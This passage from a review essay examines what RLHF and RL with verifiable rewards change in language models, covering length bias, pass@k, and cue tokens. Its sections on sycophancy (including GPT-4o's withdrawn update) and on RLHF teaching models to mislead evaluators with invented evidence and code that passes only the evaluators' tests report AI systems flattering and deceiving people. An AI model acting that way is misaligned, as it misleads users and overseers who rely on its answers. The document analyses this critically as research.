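This definition answers the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, because a model may need a lot of data to reach its best score even if a little information takes it most of the way. But the redefined hypothesis no longer claims that tuning changes only style. A model that goes from under 30% correct to 72% has changed in more than style, however few bits the change took. The result fits the idea that tuning brings out abilities already within the model's reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026)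 calls this elicitation, as opposed to creation, and argues that neither SFT nor RL is automatically one or the other.

### What preference rewards favour

The length of a reply is easy to measure, which makes it a good test of how far RLHF rewards appearance. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model with three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the reward rose. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after RL, only 2% of the rise in reward remained, compared with 27% on a dialogue set and 53% on technical questions. Few of the WebGPT answers could be matched by length this way, so they repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter. In that comparison, 15% of the rise remained.

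Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have liked length too. But length alone can't explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length-trained model wrote and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Even a crude reward for appearance can therefore improve the content a little, but a reward model that barely outperforms a length target has not captured much of what people value.

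Evaluators have since learned to correct for length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots, agreed more closely with a ranking by human votes after such a correction (0.98, up from 0.94). Reward models have also changed. In tests reported by *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. An older model chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models showed the opposite bias, choosing correctly 75% to 85% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56% to 71% when it was verbose.

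Raters may also prefer replies that agree with them, and the effect of this preference goes beyond style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the consequences from the KL-penalised optimum. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model endorses it 30% of the time. If endorsements receive 0.5 more reward than corrections and the KL penalty weight β is 0.25, the optimum raises the rate of endorsement to 76%. If corrections receive more reward, the same training makes endorsement less common.

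To see whether agreement or correction more often earns the higher reward, the researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models usually, but not reliably, scored corrections higher. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies then raised the rate of agreement on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and lowered it on the others.

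OpenAI met the problem in GPT-4o, which millions of people were using. It finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its standard evaluations had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

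OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account is a diagnosis rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. A model that starts endorsing a false belief tells people something different, though it may still be as able to work out the right answer. The claim that preference training teaches only style does not easily account for this change, which goes beyond wording but may leave the underlying ability intact.

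### Does RLHF teach models to mislead?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report a more worrying effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one general and one specific to the task. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 if the code passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

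People then judged the answers, with up to three minutes for a question and ten for a program. They approved of the models' output after RLHF 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong QuALITY answers they judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the share of wrong programs they judged correct rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong choices with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

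*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), a critique on the blog track of a machine-learning conference, argues that much of this came from faults in the set-up. It reports that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In a check by GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not get the story at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, which left little to reward except a persuasive argument.

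The critics fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose during RLHF from 49%, about chance, to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

This is only a partial replication. It covers one of the three settings, and the critics did not repeat the study with human judges, so they have not shown that people would be misled less often. They also changed the model and the prompting when they restored the missing text. When they put the truncation back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the story mattered a great deal. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so missing text alone doesn't explain it. The critics did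 not rerun the training for the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators also work without all the facts. That is true of some evaluators, but the paper never mentions the truncation, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. They seem to be right about the question-answering results.

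The repaired experiment also counts against the claim that preference training teaches only style. RLHF with a reward model trained on general human preferences, with no answer key, raised accuracy by 23 points once the reward model had the text needed to judge the answers. Some of that gain may have come from teaching the model to use a reading ability it already had. The critics attribute its low starting accuracy partly to limited SFT, and they did not test whether a better prompt would have raised it.

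### Feedback without human raters

Developers can also replace the human raters with a language model. In RL from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares responses according to written principles, often called a constitution, and training uses its judgments as the reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that early studies found this about as effective as human feedback, or better. The result is puzzling when a model learns from its own judgments, because the principles are the only new information it gets about right and wrong.

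*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers an explanation called the latent value hypothesis. On this account, pretraining text contains many arguments about what is harmful or fair, so a base model already represents these distinctions internally. It makes little use of them when continuing text, because most text has nothing to do with values. Asking which of two responses is less harmful makes the model use these distinctions, and training on the answers then connects them to what the model writes.

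Young's mathematical version treats the model's internal state for a response as a list of numbers, h, and assumes the response's true safety is h · v* plus noise, where v* is a fixed direction in that space. The base model favours responses along another direction, w, and when given the constitution, it judges them along a third, v_c. Training with a KL penalty of strength β moves the favoured direction from w to w + v_c ÷ β. In the simplest case, a small shift of this kind improves safety exactly when v_c points at least partly the same way as v*.

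In a two-dimensional example, the safe direction v* is (1, 0), the base model's direction w is (0.1, 0.995), and the constitution's direction v_c is (0.95, 0.31). The base model's direction has only 0.1 of its length along the safe axis. With β = 1, the new direction w + βv_c is (1.05, 1.305), which has 0.63 of its length along that axis. A bad constitution, with v_c = (−0.8, 0.6), would turn the model towards unsafe responses. The theory also implies that this kind of feedback cannot draw out distinctions that pretraining failed to encode.

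Young ran no new experiments, but some existing findings fit his argument. He cites Arditi and colleagues, who found a single internal direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models and could find it even in base models. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) tested ten values in five models and found that conflicts between them partly share an internal axis, which partly supports the linear assumption, though the pattern was fragile for pairs of protective values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the priorities of models trained on value-laden text from the start of pretraining moved towards the intended constitution. However, with only 16 values to rank, no single training recipe differed significantly from chance.

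Young's theory also depends on a gap between what a model represents and what it answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured such a gap by using simple classifiers to read information from the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, the classifiers could tell whether a statement containing a negation was true, but several base models answered such questions badly until post-training corrected them. Post-training on average worsened answers about whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although the classifiers could still read that information from the internal states. In the two models with a saved copy from each training stage, this decline arose during SFT and came from weights in the early layers. Tuning can therefore change how a model's early layers work while leaving most of what the model represents in place.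 These results make Young's theory more credible, but they do not test RL from AI feedback.

### How much of the style claim holds for RLHF?

Much of what makes a tuned chatbot more popular is style. A prompt with three examples can reproduce much of an RLHF model's style, and in one early setup nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers. A higher preference score is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more capable.

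RLHF changes more than a model's style. It also affects whether the model refuses a dangerous request or corrects a user's mistake, and it can make the model's answers more or less accurate. These are changes in what the model does with its knowledge.

RLHF has not been proven to also give a model abilities that its base model lacked. Llama 2's chat models improved at mathematics more than a new last layer could explain, but they had also been through SFT. Singhal, Wen and the ICLR critics each measured a model before and after the RL stage, and only the critics found a large gain in accuracy. Crediting that gain to a new ability would require showing that the starting model could not have matched it with a better prompt.

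## Can a model solve problems after RL that it could not solve before?

Researchers who study RLVR usually test whether RL added a new ability by giving the base model many attempts at the same problems. If the base model solves a problem once in a few hundred tries, they say it could already solve the problem and that RL only made success more frequent. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

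### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt, while another has a 60% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@60 | Pass@256 |
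|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattershot | 2% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| Steady | 42% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the scattershot model is the base model and the steady one is the same model after RL, then RL seems to have taught it a great deal when we measure by pass@1. When we measure by pass@256, the model seems to have lost the ability to solve nearly a third of the test problems.

Researchers don't know p exactly, so they sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as the probability that k responses chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. That probability is 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four responses is correct, as in the 17 × 24 example, the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

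### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues plotted pass@k curves for a range of open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They tested each pair on six benchmarks, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME competition, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They made similar comparisons for code and for mathematics questions with pictures, but started from instruction-tuned models.

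On every benchmark, the RL model solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base model caught up when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Two RL models with especially strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but they also fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The base models had a plain prompt with no worked examples, so a better prompt might have raised their scores further.

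The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. On a batch of about fifty coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the RL model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model gives the tokens in a text high probabilities. On two AIME problems, the RL model's responses had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical output. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because perplexity averages over tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%. If that token begins the key step, the base model will almost never write the solution.

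The comparison with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k tested, so comparing pass@k scores can detect new abilities when training supplies them. But distillation also gives a model more help than RLVR does, since it provides whole solutions rather than only scores for the model's own answers.

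Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH set, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy had more than doubled, while pass@256 had hardly changed. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%. Pass@256 fell clearly only later in training, and the drop looks at least partly like overtraining. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the same 2,000 problems nearly 29 times in 450 steps. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems.

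This supports the claim that short RL runs of this kind add little or nothing to what the model can solve in 256 attempts. The stronger claim, that RL narrows the range of problems the model can solve, depends more on how long the model is trained and on what.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the narrowing to how seldom training samples a rare success. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so the problem counts as almost solved under pass@256. But a training group of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no success, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights and making the output less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before training has reinforced it.

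Zhou tested a modified algorithm to reduce this narrowing. If the base model failed all eight trial attempts at a training problem, the algorithm did not use the reward for that problem and only penalised drift from the base model. Across three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, this beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and large-k coverage, so the narrowing is at least partly avoidable. But Zhou claims only that the method preserves solutions the base model already had, not that it finds new ones.

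Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the RL model's sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's. The RL model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each problem (large k), so lost variety doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Could the base model be guessing?

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries on about 64% of problems. Base models don't guess uniformly, but this calculation shows how much luck could raise scores when k, the number of tries, is large.

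Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an extreme case of how guessing can raise pass@k. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers among them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. A model that solves every problem but only rarely has a Cover@0.5 of zero, while one that consistently solves 70% of the problems and none of the others has a Cover@0.5 of 70%. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%, so pass@256 barely measures how dependable a model is.

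The choice of measure affects the answer. On unfamiliar versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, Dragoi and colleagues found that GRPO raised the share of problems the model solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. On the unfamiliar probability questions, the starting model still led at very large k, but its lead depended on problems it solved less than about 2% of the time.

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. At least one solution reasoned correctly for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, and for 23 of the RL model's 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of those that the base model solved, five out of six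 had a correct solution, excluding one unclear case. For the RL model, four out of six did. They also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed for code too.

These samples are small, but they make it hard to attribute all of the base model's late successes to chance. They also show how much the result depends on the marker. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model chooses the right formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73. A marker could pass this solution for its method or fail it for its arithmetic.

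Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the strict standard on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model graded each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

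On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the strict measure, the RL model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they appeared after its training data ended. The other benchmarks gave less support for a gain from RL. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model reasoned correctly within a few attempts anyway. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the RL data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

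This is good evidence that flawed solutions had inflated the base model's AIME scores, but the estimate of how much depends on an imperfect judge. The judge was trained on a larger reasoning model's output, and the standard counts incomplete reasoning as wrong, so it may have rejected solutions that were terse but sound.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of responses contain correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41, and GRPO gives responses with correct reasoning an average advantage of about +1.0 and those with faulty reasoning about −0.4. This explanation holds only if correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning, so it fails where a bad habit happens to work. Even when the condition holds, progress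 can be slow. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Experiments with known training data

Outsiders rarely know which problems and methods were in a base model's pretraining data, so they can't tell whether a solution is new to the model. Several teams have avoided this problem by inventing tasks and controlling what the model learns before RL.

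Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A program checked every step, so a correct answer reached through wrong steps didn't count.

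RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems within the pretraining range, whichever problems it trained on. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, consistently helped, even on test problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's pass@128 was close to zero. RL on much easier or much harder problems did not produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". The result is consistent with RL making the model more reliable at each operation, which would let it complete longer chains.

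The base model also needed to have seen some of a problem's setting in pretraining. RL could transfer skills to another kind of story if about 1% of the pretraining data consisted of the simplest problems set in that kind of story, but not if the share was 0.1% or zero.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 8 from 9, 3 and 5 by writing 9 ÷ 3 + 5, which has the pattern A/B + C. The researchers removed this pattern and its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D, from the RL data.

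The model learned the missing patterns anyway, starting with the three-number pattern. Before RL, it had sometimes written expressions of these shapes, but very rarely for puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. RL therefore seems to have taught it when to use a pattern it could already write. In this experiment, RL had never rewarded a solution of the kind the model learned to produce, though a strict defender of the sharpening claim could still say that the model already had the parts.

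Some patterns remained difficult. To write A/(B − C/D), the model has to commit to dividing A before it has computed the divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used division patterns of this shape, compared with 88% for balanced ones such as (A + B)/(C + D).

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked what a model must know before RL can teach it to combine skills. They invented biographies, had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise some of the facts, and gave it others only in the prompt. For example, the model might have to read the name of a publication's new chief editor in the prompt, then recall who that editor's business partner is and what the partner's occupation is.

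One copy of the model learned through SFT to answer some questions from memory and others from the prompt, but its SFT included no mixed questions, which need both. A second copy had SFT on mixed questions. Both copies then had RL on mixed questions. RL gave the first copy a lead over its pre-RL version that lasted to k = 512, the largest value tested, while the second copy's lead was gone by k = 32. Before RL, the second copy had answered 90% of mixed questions that followed familiar chains of relations but only 18% of those with unfamiliar relations, so SFT had taught it particular chains more than a general method. Copies that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well after RL.

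Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic with remainders, with arbitrary symbols standing for the numbers. Some problems asked the model to carry out a series of operations, and others asked it to recover an unknown starting number from the result. The model could solve both kinds by working forwards or backwards, but forwards was easier for the first kind and backwards for the second. The researchers used SFT on short problems to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct either one method or a random mixture of both, then trained it with RL on longer problems.

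| Methods taught by SFT | Accuracy on long problems before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had been shown both methods learned to use the right one for each kind of problem. The model that had been shown only the backward method went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems with an unknown but made no progress on the calculations. RL made the models better at using and choosing between methods they had been shown, but no model discovered a method it had not been shown.

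Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit when they linked problems together so that the answer to one became an input to the next. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if SFT had included chains of two, but it brought no improvement on chains if SFT had included only single problems.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, got an even more negative result with a programming task. Qwen3-8B was given three examples of a grid before and after a transformation and had to write a program that performed the transformation, using a special language with 119 operations. After SFT on single operations, the model wrote no correct two-operation program in 512 attempts at each of 500 tasks. GRPO left pass@64 at 1% or below in each of four configurations.

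With 100 two-operation examples in the SFT data, pass@64 reached 20.4%. GRPO then added 2.1 points, but its advantage was no longer detectable by k = 512. Using 250 examples instead of 100 raised pass@64 to 35.2% without any RL. The examples also had to be irreducible, meaning that no single operation could replace the two. When the examples allowed that shortcut, pass@64 stayed below 1%.

Both teams note that their findings conflict with work by Yuan and colleagues, who reported that RL taught a model to combine functions it had learned separately. The results of Cheng and colleagues also seem to conflict with the two teams' findings, but differences in what the models had been trained on explain much of this. Cheng and colleagues trained each skill separately on questions with two to five linked steps, so the model could already use the result of one step in the next before RL began. It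 had not yet combined remembered facts with facts from the prompt. In Ma and Anand's failed runs, by contrast, the model had not been trained on any combinations.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, propose a theory that supports the same conclusion. They distinguish skills, such as substituting a value into an equation, from routing, or deciding which earlier result to use next. A worked solution shows both at once, and a model that imitates it may never learn to separate them. RL makes the model try variations, and the reward favours those in which the parts fit together. In experiments with invented operations on strings, models generalised better after training on compound solutions than after training on isolated skills. RL helped most when SFT had covered all the parts and the RL problems required new combinations of them.

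There is decent evidence that RL can produce combinations that the starting model hardly ever produced, and that this is easiest when the model has already learned to combine something. It is much less clear whether RL can teach a model to combine things if it has not already learned to do so. Yuan and colleagues say it can, but two later teams could not get this to happen in their own tasks.

### Longer training and better-chosen problems

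Critics of Yue and colleagues often reply that the RL runs were too short. Their best-known example is ProRL (2025), which studied prolonged RL. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss at large k. They also cite a study of AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, that found gains for k up to 1,024. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose own runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, accept that new abilities may appear when RL continues on hard problems.

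Extra training steps alone are unlikely to be enough. In the Omni-MATH run, more steps on the same 2,000 problems lowered pass@256. Longer training probably needs a supply of harder problems as the model improves, each just easy enough for the model to solve at that stage.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, built such a supply. In each of three rounds, they first measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each training problem, up to a limit of 256. They then picked ten problems that had taken more than 32 attempts and ten that the model had never solved, and briefly trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20. Finally, they ran GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level.

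Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, this recipe raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. RL alone doesn't account for the gain, because the teacher's solutions brought in methods from outside the model, as distillation does. But the recipe used strikingly few solutions, so a little outside help on problems just beyond the model's reach may be enough for RL to build on.

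### Why do the experiments disagree?

Whether RL lets a model solve new problems depends partly on how much pretraining had already covered. Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500, which left few unsolved problems for RL to add. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing on problems inside their pretraining range. But coverage can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B also failed 31% of the Omni-MATH test problems in all 256 attempts, and ordinary RL didn't reduce that share either.

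Those failures have more to do with difficulty. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, it can improve on that problem only by practicing easier ones that use the same steps. Zhang and colleagues built their problems from the same few operations, so practice on problems that needed 12 operations helped with problems that needed 18. Competition problems are less uniform, and one may need an idea that no easier problem in the training set uses.

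The size of k matters too. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@128 on that problem is 12%, and its pass@10,000 is nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 128 attempts and Cheng and colleagues at 512. Ma and Anand saw a small lead at k = 64 that they could no longer detect at 512, and some of the other leads might also shrink with more attempts. The positive results still have value, but "RL created a new ability" and "RL made a one-in-10,000 success common" can describe the same experiment.

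### Is a thousand attempts a fair meaning of "could"?

Drawing many samples per problem (a large k) is a sensible way to test where an ability came from. If the base model sometimes writes a sound solution, the ingredients came from pretraining rather than RL. The test works best when someone has checked the reasoning and k is far below the number of samples at which guessing would succeed.

Counting a problem as solved when one of a thousand answers is right greatly overstates what a model can do. Nobody would say that a student can solve a problem because one of her thousand answers was right, particularly if she couldn't say which one. A user who asks a question once gets one answer. With a reliable automatic check, a user can sample a thousand answers and keep one that passes, at a thousand times the cost. Without a check, the user can't reliably tell which answer is correct.

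The difference grows when problems depend on one another. Suppose a task consists of five problems, each after the first needing the previous answer, and the steady model can solve each of them. It completes the whole task in 7.8% of attempts. The scattershot model, which solves each problem 2% of the time, completes the task about once in 312 million attempts. If a model counts as able to solve something when it succeeds within 256 attempts, both models could already solve each of the five problems, but only the steady one could complete the task.

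If someone can check each answer before the model moves on, the gap nearly closes, and the less reliable model finishes after about 250 attempts on average. Most long tasks don't have a check at every step, so the base model's rare successes are of little use on them.

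## Which words and which weights account for the gain?

Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves before and after RL, but it doesn't show what the training changed. To find out, some teams move words between the responses of the original and RL-trained models and measure how much of the gain moves with them. Others compare the two models' internal states or weights. In most of these experiments, a small part of the response or of the network accounts for much of the gain. Whether that makes RL superficial depends on what the small part does.

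### Two tokens at the start

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) examines how the base model Olmo-3-7B begins its answers to MATH-500 problems. The prompt had no final period, so most responses began by adding one. A blank line followed the period in 50% of correct responses and 14% of incorrect ones, and after the blank line the model nearly always wrote "Okay".

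They then started every response with this opening, two fixed tokens (a period with a blank line, then "Okay"), and let the unaltered base model write the rest. Accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% when its responses started with "Alright" and a comma, about as high as after RL.

One problem asks how many students attend a school if 834 of them, two thirds of the total, take music. When Olmo's response began with a line break and "Answer", the model gave 1002 and stopped after five tokens. When it began with the two-token cue, the model set up the fraction, worked for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251.

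Longer responses don't fully explain the improvement. The cue raised the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses twice as long as the cued ones and scored worse than no cue. Arbitrary openings don't work either. With a random token after the blank line, accuracy was between 33% and 47%.

Wang and colleagues searched for the cue without needing an answer key. They took the 20 openings the model was most likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed with one another most often.

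RL makes the same opening more common. In the team's own training run, the probability that Olmo starts with the two-token cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same text, the base and RL models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and mostly agreed after that. The team also had one model write the opening, through the second token after the first blank line, and the other model write the rest.

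| Opening written by | Rest written by | Correct on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

The last row is the most informative because the base model needed no help after the opening. The second row is harder to interpret because, when the base model answers at once, its opening can already contain the wrong answer, and the RL model then has little chance to correct it.

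These results fit the sharpening claim better than the style claim. The cue is a tiny change to the response, but it brings the base model level with the tuned one by making it work out answers, not just tidy up answers it had already worked out. Without any cue, the base model already solved 94% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the cue raised that only to 95%.

Some of what RL taught was also tied to a particular prompt. A larger model, Olmo-3-32B, scored 90% after RL with the prompt used in training but only 54% with a differently worded one. Supplying the cue raised the lower score to 92%. The base model scored 91.5% with the same unfamiliar prompt when its responses began with just a blank line, so on these problems RL seems to have added little beyond a tendency to begin responses in a way that leads to correct answers.

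### Where the cue gets its effect

Olmo 3's developers publish their training data, so Wang and colleagues could trace the association. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the mid-training data. A model trained on many worked solutions that begin this way could learn to predict careful working after the word.

To test this, the researchers took an earlier copy of Olmo-3-7B and repeated a short version of mid-training on 10 billion tokens, once with the original data and once with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. They then made each model begin its answers with a blank line and "Chicken". The model trained on the original data got 2.4% of MATH-500 problems right, and on one factorization problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data got 37.2% right, about the same as it got with "Okay". In other contexts it still used "chicken"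 for a bird or food.

"Okay" still improved accuracy in the edited model, perhaps because it had already done so before mid-training. But the probability of the model writing "Okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. A cue can therefore keep its effect while becoming too rare for RL to realistically find.

The effect disappeared when the researchers also placed "Okay" in front of short questions in the mid-training data. The cue then made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data. After that change, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy to 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step".

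Mid-training therefore greatly affects what one can conclude from RL on a base model. A model that starts to check its work during RL may seem to have learned this from the reward, when its developers had already trained it on thousands of examples. RL then only has to find opening words that lead to text like those examples. Much of the credit for the reasoning then belongs to an earlier stage of training, though this doesn't make the reasoning fake.

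If the same account is right, cues should fail in models that lack the association. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B. With their main prompt, 94% of its responses contained no extractable answer. This is consistent with the account but doesn't prove it, because Llama differs from Olmo in many other ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only two or three points from the best openings, but it already wrote out solutions without being prompted and started at 63%.

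### A few hundred later choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues asked how much of the gain comes after the opening. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base. RL had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled each token from the base model unless the base and RL models had different most likely next tokens given the response so far. In that case, they used the RL model's most likely token.

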